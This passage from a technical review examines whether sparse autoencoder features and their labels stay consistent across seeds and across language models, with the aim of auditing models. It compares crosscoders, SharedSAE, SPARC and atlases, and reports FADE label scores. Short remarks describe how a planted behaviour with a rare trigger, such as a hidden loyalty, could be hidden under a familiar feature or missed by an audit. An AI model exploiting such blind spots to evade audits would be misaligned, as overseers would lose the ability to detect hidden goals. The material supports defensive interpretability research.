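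### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the *seed*. If SAEs recovered a fixed set of features from a model, the seed would hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

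One study ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. It counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features passed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 30% did.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

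Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or allowed more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours barely changed the result.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

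Gerasimov and colleagues report a result that looks better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines the looser and stricter counts separately, and readers need to know which count a percentage refers to.

The instability arises partly because several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can build any vector in that plane using only positive strengths, and the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees can too. Each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, so the highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features, although they cover the same plane.

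Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with known features. They built activations of width 32 from 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the learned features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds also occupied similar regions of activation space, so the explanation is plausible for real models, though it may not cover every unstable feature.

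*Identifiability* is the question of whether the data determine a unique dictionary or allow many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a model may have no single set of "true" features to recover.

The unstable features seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. But the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An auditor looking for a behaviour with a rare trigger cannot safely ignore features just because they contribute little on ordinary text.

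### What a failed match means

If a feature in the target's SAE has no match in another model's SAE, the other model may lack the concept, or its SAE may have divided up the activations differently. Seed differences alone could produce many missing matches. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the same model, 35% of the features in a dictionary of 32,768 had no match in the other eight. An auditor who thought each SAE came from a different model would have concluded that these roughly 11,500 features were unique to one model.

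The auditor can train a second SAE on each model to measure how many features two SAEs of the same model share. If they share 42% of their features, finding that SAEs of two different models share 40% is almost no evidence that the models differ.

A check that takes less compute uses statistics from a single training run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six such statistics predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only how often a feature was active gave an AUROC of 0.610. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

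The same problem can arise when training an atlas. Wu and Che use BatchTopK, which Gerasimov and colleagues found no more stable than TopK. Wu and Che's budget of 100 to 200 active features per token is also in a range where stability may be falling. They trained on far less text than Gerasimov and colleagues, who still found about 8% of features unstable after 10 billion tokens. These figures don't apply directly to a dictionary of four models, but they are a reason to train an atlas with several seeds and compare the features.

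Wu and Che trained with three seeds, and the reconstruction scores hardly changed, with Llama's FVU in Atlas B rounding to 0.31 each time. Similar scores don't establish that the features recurred. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained with limited computing power whose reconstruction seemed to have settled while the similarity of their decoder directions was still close to chance.

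### Separate SAEs on different models

The 2025 version of *Towards Universality* includes the seed comparison that an auditor would need. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature that correlated with it most strongly over 1 million tokens.

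| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A new set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |

The search covered nearly 590,000 Mamba features, so some good matches would turn up by chance. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of chance with random SAEs, for which the average correlation had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. The real correlations are far higher.

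The average for Mamba is 0.319 short of a perfect score. New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model fall short by 0.194, about 60% as much. Retraining Pythia adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044. These subtractions are rough because the averages describe different sets of partners, but most of the apparent disagreement between the two models may come from the SAEs.

The result is strong evidence that the two architectures learn many similar features. However, both models had the same tokenizer and training text, which favours agreement. The best matches also tend to be the simplest features. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while an auditor is more likely to care about features related to refusal or deception.

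Lan and colleagues asked whether features are arranged similarly in different models, even if they don't match one by one. They paired features by activation correlation, then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, had no word in common among their top tokens, or included a feature matched with several others. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

They then used two measures that ignore rotations to compare the decoder directions. SVCCA measures how well linear maps can line up the two sets of directions. RSA checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero.

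These scores are evidence that the features that survived the filters have a similar overall layout, but they don't cover the other 80%. They are also a poor measure of how well individual features match. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

Decoder cosine is riskier still between models, even when the SAEs have equal widths. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. The SAEs' decoder directions matched well, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the variance explained was negative in most layers, meaning the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotating the activations to fit the first copy raised the variance explained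 to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann concludes that the copies' activation spaces differ by a random rotation. If so, the high cosines are puzzling, because the rotation should also have moved the directions of any shared features. One possible cause is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Its SAEs all used the same seed, so matches between its dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point.

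Good reconstruction after the rotation doesn't prove that individual features match either. McCann's post about the same work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports scores of 0.94 to 0.98 for random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a rotation that aligns only the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

### One SAE for a model and its fine-tuned version

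An auditor doesn't need to match features if both models can use the same SAE, which is possible when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so the two activation spaces start out identical and may stay close if the training is modest. The auditor can then apply the original model's SAE to both models, and feature 500, for example, has the same encoder weights, direction and label in each.

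This gives a common index with almost no extra work. The auditor can run the same prompts through both models and list the features whose strengths changed. With separate SAEs, seed differences would make features harder to match, even between closely related models. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B using separate SAEs of different types and sizes. After filtering, they kept only 7% of the feature pairs, with an average correlation of 0.66.

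A shared SAE can mislabel a concept that fine-tuning adds. Suppose the original SAE has features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds a concept with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). At strength 5, the new concept produces the activation (3, 0, 4). An encoder that scores features by their overlap with the activation assigns strength 3 to the old feature (1, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 4) unexplained. The auditor sees an increase in a familiar feature, with a label unrelated to the new concept. The only sign of the problem is the reconstruction error, which is 64% of the activation's squared length.

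Longer training can move the activation space. In the same post, McCann compared two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m model, from step 3,000 and the final step, 143,000. An SAE's explained variance was 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. The test covered a single layer of one small model, and most fine-tuning is much shorter, but it shows that an SAE may not transfer between two models even when one was trained from the other.

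Before relying on the index, the auditor should compare the SAE's reconstruction error in the two models on the same text, including chat if the audit concerns chat. A large increase in the fine-tuned model means that the old features no longer describe its activations well. A small increase suggests that they still describe most activations well, but a new feature that is rarely active would hardly affect the average error. Fine-tuning also changes the later layers, so a feature with the same direction and strength in both models may affect the output differently. The auditor can check this only by intervening in each model.

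## One coordinate system for many models

A model and its fine-tuned version can share an SAE because their activation spaces start out identical. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have no common starting point, so an auditor who wants one list of features for all three has to build it.

A list of features works as a *coordinate system* if feature $j$ means the same thing in every model compared. For each model $m$, the auditor needs the feature's strength $z_{m,j}$ on each token and its direction $d_{m,j}$. Separately trained SAEs don't share a coordinate system, because the feature numbers in one are unrelated to those in another.

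### Why separately trained dictionaries don't line up

A pairwise crosscoder gives only two models a common feature numbering. Comparing every pair of $n$ models therefore takes $n(n-1)/2$ crosscoders, or ten for five models. If each has 131,072 features, like those of Jiralerspong and Bricken, the auditor has about 1.3 million features to label. Llama appears in four of the ten crosscoders, each time with an unrelated numbering. Wu and Che call such coordinates "incommensurable".

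The auditor could try to link the dictionaries through the models they have in common. The Llama–Qwen and Llama–Mistral crosscoders both contain directions in Llama's activation space, so cosine similarity can match their features. But the crosscoders come from separate training runs, and the seed experiments of Paulo and Belrose suggest that many features would have no match. Errors also build up along a chain of matches. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so if feature A matches B and B matches C at that cutoff, A and C can be about 91 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity near zero.

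Pairing every model with Llama would reduce the number of crosscoders to four, but every other comparison would then pass through Llama. If Qwen and Mistral share a feature that Llama lacks, neither dictionary has a useful Llama direction for it, so the auditor can't use Llama to match the feature between them.

An atlas covers the whole panel of models, but its feature numbers apply only to one trained copy. Atlas A has a phishing feature, and one of the closest among the examples Wu and Che list for Atlas B is feature 53858, which responds to cracking passwords, stealing confidential information and sabotage. The two features overlap, but their labels are not interchangeable.

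Retraining an atlas on the same panel also changes the features' numbering, even if the new run learns the same features, because their order depends on random starting weights. Matching could restore the order but could not recover features that the new run failed to learn. An auditor who wants to compare reports over several years therefore has to keep one copy of the atlas and name that copy in each report. Gerasimov and colleagues partly addressed the problem by pooling the distinct features from many seeds to build SAEs that were more stable and explained as much variance as before.

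### How joint dictionaries select features

Training one dictionary on all the models gives their features a common numbering. In a crosscoder or an atlas, the models share one code, so their feature strengths match by definition. Other designs compute a separate code from each model's activations, so an auditor can check whether the strengths match.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced one such design, USAE, for image models. Each model has an encoder and a decoder. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting code to rebuild the activations of every model $j$:

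$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(h_i - b_i)\big), \qquad \hat h_j = D_j z .$$

After training, an auditor can encode one model without running the others. But USAE has no rule that makes the encoders select the same features for the same input.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 features on three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. They used an entropy score to measure how evenly the models use each feature. The score is 1 if all three models use the feature equally often, about 0.63 if two use it equally often and the third never does, and 0 if only one model uses it. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with over 1,000 features in the cluster around 1.

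Models can use a feature equally often but on different inputs. If each model activates a feature on a different set of 100 image patches, the entropy is still 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature that is active in one model is active in all three at once. The proportion was 0.27 for DinoV2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, so a feature active in one model was usually inactive in at least one of the others.

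*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects the same features for every model by adding up the models' scores for each feature and keeping the $k$ features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected features. The training loss also includes a term for *cross-reconstruction*, rebuilding one model's activations from another model's code.

The SPARC experiments used the image model DINO and the image and text encoders of CLIP. The agreement score compares the labels of the 50 test images that activated a feature most strongly in each encoder. Identical sets of labels score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

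| Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.80 |
| Shared | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

USAE scored 0.22 on the same test. Most of SPARC's advantage comes from the shared selection, and some of that advantage is automatic. If the method selects a feature on exactly 50 test images, those images are the top 50 for every encoder in which the feature has a positive strength on all of them, so the labels match perfectly whatever the encoders represent.

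### SharedSAE and the gated dictionary

Adding raw scores causes trouble when one model has much larger activations than the others. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues therefore scale each model's list of scores $a_m$ to length 1 before adding:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\Big).$$

Suppose two models score three features as (60, 80, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The raw totals are 60.8, 80 and 0.6, so with $k=1$ the method selects the middle feature, which the second model does not use. The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), with totals of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the method selects the first feature, which is strong in both models. The scaling affects only the selection, so the strengths in the codes are still 60 and 0.8.

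In a trial without scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the combined score, and Llama and OLMo supplied almost none. This imbalance was barely visible in the reconstruction scores, which averaged 91.9% of what dedicated SAEs achieved, compared with 93.0% with scaling.

SharedSAE also trains each encoder to work alone. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all the others. These steps raised Gemma's FVE from 0.155 to 0.727 when its own encoder selected the features. As in SPARC, the loss includes cross-reconstruction, but SharedSAE first rescales the code to suit the receiving model.

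A design from November 2026 goes further and gives the models a common decoder. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that USAE and SPARC align only the feature numbers, while each model keeps its own set of directions. Their method projects every model's activations to the same width and passes them through one encoder. A learned gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1 then divides each feature's strength between a shared decoder and a private decoder for that model:

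$$\hat h_m = D_{\text{shared}}(g \odot z_m) + D_m^{\text{private}}\big((1-g) \odot z_m\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A feature with strength 10 and a gate of 0.9 sends 9 to the shared decoder and 1 to the private one. The loss pushes the gates towards 0 or 1 and rewards the models for activating the same shared features with similar strengths.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the two decoders together explained 60% of the variance and the shared decoder alone explained about 54%, compared with 71% for separate SAEs. Zhu and Luo also used the shared reconstructions to find the same image in another model's activations. This worked up to 100 times better than searching the projected activations directly. But that baseline is weak because each model has its own random projection, so there is no reason to expect the projected vectors to match.

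For an auditor, a common numbering of features matters more than a common decoder, because steering a model still requires a direction in that model's own activation space. The division into shared and private features is more useful, but it depends on how strongly the loss pushes the gates apart, and Zhu and Luo have no principled way to set that strength. They also tested the method only on image models.

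For language models, Kim and colleagues train a single SAE on a shared activation space. This also gives the models' features a common numbering, even though the training data doesn't identify which model produced each activation. One feature responds to cardinal numbers in all the models, and another to a variety of nationality terms. They report an overlap of about 60% between models' active features. With 32 features active per model on a piece of text, two models typically share about 24 of the 40 that are active in at least one of them.

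### Reconstruction on four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using about 4 million matched positions in English educational web text. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time, and covers a layer at about 85% of each model's depth. They trained the alternatives on the same data:

| Dictionary | Average FVE, all models select | Average FVE, one model selects | Average KL |
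|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | – | 0.831 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.330 |
| USAE | – | 0.760 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | 0.869 |

With one model selecting, SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that dedicated SAEs explain. The effect on predictions is larger, with average KL divergence rising by about a fifth and Qwen's rising from 0.186 to 0.309. An auditor who mainly wants to describe Qwen would lose some fidelity by using the shared dictionary instead of a dedicated SAE.

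Gemma accounts for much of the difference between SharedSAE and the baselines. Without Gemma, the crosscoder's FVE averages 0.687. SPARC's FVE is 0.251 for Gemma when Gemma selects alone, and 0.734 for the others. Gemma has the most extreme activation scale, which SharedSAE's scaling addresses. Wu and Che's atlases have the same structure as the crosscoder but may not share its failure on Gemma. Their loss corrects for scale, and their Gemma model's reconstruction error is in the middle of the panel's range.

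SPARC and USAE were also designed for images, so Ognev and colleagues had to adapt them. They used the released SPARC code but wrote their own versions of USAE and the crosscoder.

Depth may matter too, since Wu and Che's atlases use a layer at 60% depth. In an earlier trial at about half depth and with less data, SharedSAE explained 92% to 96% as much variance as the dedicated SAEs.

### Do the models agree on the features?

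Good reconstruction would be possible even if each model used feature 500 for something different. Ognev and colleagues therefore let each model select features alone and compared the results:

| Measure | SharedSAE | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | USAE | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that all four models select on a token, out of 128 | 59 | – | 50 | 49 |
| Top 50 positions that two models share, median per feature | 31.5 | 13.5 | 28 | 0 |
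| Correlation of strengths between models, median per feature | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The four models agree on about 59 of the 128 features per token, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared features carry most of the information. Using them alone gives an average FVE of 0.725, compared with 0.803 for all 128.

SPARC's median correlations of zero exaggerate its failure. When features are selected using Gemma alone, only 7,719 are used, compared with 31,097 for OLMo. In pairs that include Gemma, the comparison covers mainly frequently active features, and the median correlation is between 0.74 and 0.77. In the other pairs, thousands of rarely active features pull the median down to zero. Ognev and colleagues also used less-trained copies of SPARC and USAE for these comparisons than for the reconstruction test.

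What the features do is less consistent across models. Ognev and colleagues used the input and output scores from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which rate a feature by the tokens that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, so a feature's output score in one model accounts for only about 23% of the variation in its output score in another.

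They also tested the features' effects directly. For 280 features, they added the feature's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose the most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This probably understates the similarity, because equivalent words in different languages count as different tokens. For a feature about geological layers, Gemma promoted "sedimentary" and Qwen promoted its Chinese equivalents.

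Steering gave similarly mixed results. At a moderate strength, steering 12 features raised the share of texts that expressed the feature's concept by 16 to 22 percentage points in every model, while steering random features changed it by at most 4 points. But steering features that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never made any model produce those words.

### How much agreement does training build in?

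Joint training encourages some of the same agreement that these tests measure. When all models share one selection of active features, their features are inactive on the same tokens, and those shared zeros raise the correlation. Cross-reconstruction also trains the encoders to produce similar activation strengths. A high score might therefore reflect the training method more than any similarity between the models.

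Some of the agreement clearly comes from how the dictionaries were trained. In a smaller trial, removing cross-reconstruction from the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap in top positions, while each model's own reconstruction barely changed. Ognev and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs on Qwen with different seeds and matched their features. The median correlation was 0.77, slightly below the 0.79 that SharedSAE reaches between different models. Qwen cannot be less similar to itself than to Llama, so the correlation also depends on whether the dictionaries were trained together.

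Ognev and colleagues raise the circularity objection themselves. One of their answers is a test in which each model selects alone, which removes the automatic agreement that comes from a shared selection. SPARC's median correlation falls from 0.94 when all models select together to zero in this test, while SharedSAE's falls from 0.90 to 0.79. This is good evidence that SharedSAE's encoders work independently at audit time, but it doesn't remove the influence of training, because half of SharedSAE's training steps prepare the encoders to select alone.

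The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data. The paper concludes that the agreement is a property of the models and not of the training text. The result rules out memorised text as the explanation, but encoders that have learned to agree could also agree on new text.

Other checks avoid the selection step. The layout of the decoder directions is more similar across models than expected by chance, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Ognev and colleagues describe this as weaker evidence than the selection results. They also looked at 66 features that seemed to belong to one model and had little or no measurable correlation with the others. In the raw encoder scores, 41 turned out to be shared and 24 responded in only one model, with 21 of those 24 belonging to Gemma.

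Joint training is a poor way to count differences between models, so an auditor should be careful about taking reassurance from the result that four models from different companies differ in only 24 of 32,768 features. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a standard crosscoder's loss favours shared features over exclusive ones, and SharedSAE's cross-reconstruction creates a similar pressure.

In an experiment with artificial data, Ognev and colleagues created three models from 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs matched freely afterwards, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. So a common numbering need not reduce recovery when the models have the same concepts. Real models may share only some concepts, which is a harder case.

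Their strongest answer to the circularity comes from testing models that had no part in building the dictionary. They left out each of the four models in turn, trained SharedSAE on the other three, froze it and attached the missing model. When the three original models selected the features, the new model's reconstruction reached 94% to 96% of its dedicated SAE's score. The features were learned without the new model, so the original models' selections must contain a lot of information that also applies to it. The test reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it, because the new model's encoder had learned from those selections and still computed each feature's strength from the new model's own activations.

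### Three ways to attach a new model

Besides training an encoder and a decoder, or only a decoder, Ognev and colleagues tried attaching Gemma by linear alignment. In each case, the frozen dictionary came from the other three models:

| Method | FVE as a share of the dedicated SAE's | Median correlation with other models | Features that all models select, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an encoder and a decoder | 0.984 | 0.785 | 60.3 |
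| Train only a decoder | 0.795 | – | – |
| Linear alignment | 0.692 | 0.722 | 57.5 |

Training an encoder and a decoder took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The method also worked for models less similar to the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, lost little in the process, and Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, reached 101% of its dedicated SAE's score.

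Linear alignment is based on the Atlas-Alignment method of Puri and colleagues. It maps Gemma's activations into Qwen's activation space, applies Qwen's encoder and decoder, and maps the reconstruction back. The result lacks anything the linear maps lose, which explains the low FVE. But the method selects nearly the same features as the trained encoder, so it may still be adequate for an auditor who only wants to know which labelled features are active.

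The decoder-only row has no agreement scores because the method computes no code from Gemma's activations. Its figure comes from Ognev and colleagues, who applied their own version of the method to their own dictionary and reported the result for whichever original model's code worked best. An atlas instead combines all the panel models in one encoder. However, Wu and Che got a lower FVE for Mistral when they attached it to Atlas A (0.41) than when they included it in Atlas B's panel (0.65).

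An encoder trained for the target describes it more completely, but it can also hide what is unusual about it. In half of the attachment steps, features are selected using the new model alone, and any feature in the dictionary can be chosen. More than half of SharedSAE's features are active on fewer than one token in 1,000 in every original model, so the original models do little to constrain how the new one uses them. If the target has a concept of its own, such as a planted loyalty to a company, training could assign it to one of these rarely active features. The auditor would then see a familiar feature whose label no longer applies.

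To guard against this, the auditor can compare the text that most strongly activates a feature in the target with the text that most strongly activates it in the original models. Ognev and colleagues did this for six features in three attached models, and the activation strengths correlated with those in every original model at 0.64 or higher. However, they chose these features for responding to clear concepts in all four original models, and rarely active features would be a harder test.

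## Feature labels and whether they can be reused

A common numbering saves an auditor work only if each number's label stays correct for new models. Wu and Che's atlases each have 65,536 features, too many to study one by one, so for most of them the auditor must rely on a short description that a language model wrote.

### How a language model writes a label

Training a dictionary produces directions and strengths but no names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, researchers first automated the naming for neurons in GPT-2, and Bricken and colleagues later did the same for SAE features. The usual procedure has three steps:

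1. Run the model on a large collection of text and store the passages where the feature is strongest.
2. Show those passages to a second language model, the *explainer*, with the strongest tokens marked.
3. Ask the explainer for a short description of what the passages have in common.

Wu and Che follow a protocol that also tests the label. A language model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Wu and Che don't report these scores for their atlases.

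A label can score well on this test and still be poor. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined existing labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 10% of labels that scored best on this test were only slightly better than average on two other tests and worse than average on a third, which checks whether the neuron also responds to unrelated things.

### The four FADE measures

FADE replaces the single score with four. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled just "belt", and the scores reflect different aspects of this mistake.

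*Clarity* tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes new passages from the label, and the test compares them with random passages of natural text:

$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|,$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the new passage activates the feature more strongly than the random one. Clarity is 0.9 if $p$ is 95% and zero if $p$ is 50%. The label "belt" scores low, because passages about ordinary belts don't activate the feature.

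*Responsiveness* uses only natural text. A language model rates whether each passage expresses the concept in the label. The test drops partial matches and applies the same formula to the rest. The label "belt" scores high because the passages that activate the feature do mention belts.

*Purity* uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations are reserved for the concept. It is the average precision, which is calculated by ranking the passages from strongest to weakest activation, finding the share of matches so far at each matching passage, and averaging those shares. For example, suppose a feature's ten strongest passages don't match its label, the next ten do, and the 990 weaker ones don't. Responsiveness is 0.98, because the matching passages activate the feature more strongly than 99% of the others do, but purity is only 0.33.

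*Faithfulness* tests the feature's effect on the output. The model continues random passages with the feature set to several different strengths, and a language model judges which continuations express the concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

$R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength. An increase from 10% to 28% gives a score of 0.2.

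Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from one layer of Gemma Scope, using their own labels and those on Neuronpedia, a public website of model features:

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Their own | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
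| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Labels for the larger dictionary, which is about the size of Wu and Che's atlases, are worse on all four measures. This may be because a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so each feature is harder to describe.

A better explainer improves clarity, which rose from 0.39 with Llama-3.2-1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 passages instead of 5 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

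Faithfulness is low throughout, partly because the measure gives no credit to a feature that suppresses a concept, and partly because the labels are based on text that activates the feature rather than on what the feature does. When the researchers wrote labels from the tokens that each feature promotes, faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. A label that helps an auditor recognise a feature may therefore be a poor guide to steering it.

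### Two meanings of a reusable label

Wu and Che write each atlas label once, so whether a label is still correct for a new target depends on what it is meant to describe.

A label that describes when the panel's code is active carries over to a new target. The code doesn't depend on the target, so clarity, responsiveness and purity would be identical for every target on the same text. A label that describes what the target does with the feature has to be tested again, because the new target has a new decoder direction.

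Wu and Che's example records show how easily an auditor could confuse the two:

| Atlas and feature | Label | Some of the texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| A, 40330 | Conflict, aggression, or harmful interpersonal action | "intimidate my neighbour"; "stopped by killing its aggressive cousin"; "fight your way through" |
| A, 43459 | Enabling constructions that introduce capabilities or possibilities | "allowed him to fake it"; "lets you experience meetings" |
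| B, 56224 | Severe harmful or illegal requests | "physically assault someone"; "create a bomb" |

Feature 40330 being active on a user's prompt does not show that the target has recognised a harmful request. Of the feature's three example texts, only the one about the neighbour is clearly about harming a person, and "fight your way through" could come from a game review. Even an exact label would not show what the target recognised, because the code comes from the panel.

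The label for feature 56224 also doesn't describe the feature's effect. If the feature triggered a refusal in one target but not in another, it would still have the same label in both. Its decoder support could also be the same in both, because support measures only the length of the direction.

Wu and Che have evidence that atlas features can affect a target model's behavior. They took 100 harmful prompts, added the beginning of either a refusal or a compliant answer, and ranked the atlas features by how much their strengths differed between the two versions. They then steered each target with its own directions for the top ten features. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts.

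The result is encouraging because neither target was used to train the atlas it was attached to. But it doesn't test the labels, since Wu and Che chose features by how the features responded to refusals and steered with ten at once. Their controls were harmless prompts rather than directions from unrelated features.

### Label transfer in SharedSAE

In SharedSAE, each model computes its own feature strengths, so a label that works in one model can fail in another. Ognev and colleagues measured this with FADE on a sample of 100 features, both common and rare. For each feature, an explainer wrote one label for all four models, based on passages that the models had selected jointly. The researchers then scored the label separately in each model, on text that had not been used to write it.

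Only 10.6% of label–model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9, the threshold for a reliable label. Sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause, because the rate for dedicated SAEs was also low, between 4.1% and 10.2%. Writing a separate label for each model raised the shared dictionary's rate to 21.7%, but required four labels per feature.

To test transfer, Ognev and colleagues kept the features whose shared label reached the threshold in at least one model, and averaged the scores over all four:

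| Shared labels | Share kept | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored only in models where they pass | 10.6% of pairs | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| Pass in at least one model, scored in all four | 17.2% of features | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 |

The average clarity of 0.850 is high, but it covers only about 17 features and includes the models where the labels had already passed. Together, the two rows imply that a typical label in this group passed in two or three of the four models and had a clarity of about 0.64 in the rest. So the best labels carry over, but with noticeably lower clarity in some models.

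Ognev and colleagues also dropped the filter and checked whether a label's score in one model predicts its score in another. The correlation was 0.929 for clarity and 0.919 for both responsiveness and purity, but only 0.371 for faithfulness. Testing how well a label describes when a feature is active in one model is therefore a good guide to how well it does so in the others. Testing how well it describes the feature's effects is a poor guide, because a label's faithfulness in one model accounts for only about 14% of the variation in another. The high correlations don't show that the labels are good, since a label that scores equally badly in every model also raises them.

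A second experiment had a more favourable result. Ognev and colleagues wrote four labels for each of 90 features, each label based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly in one model, and compared them only after all were finished. The four labels named the same concept for 88 features and partly agreed for the other two. However, agreement was likely because most of the features came from a list selected partly for correlated activation strengths across the models.

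Some of the labels in the FADE sample are also too vague to be useful. Two different features share the label "word-initial uppercase fragment", so an auditor searching the dictionary by label could not tell them apart. For one of them, the label from Llama's passages is "class or gourmet".

### Carrying Gemma's labels to Llama

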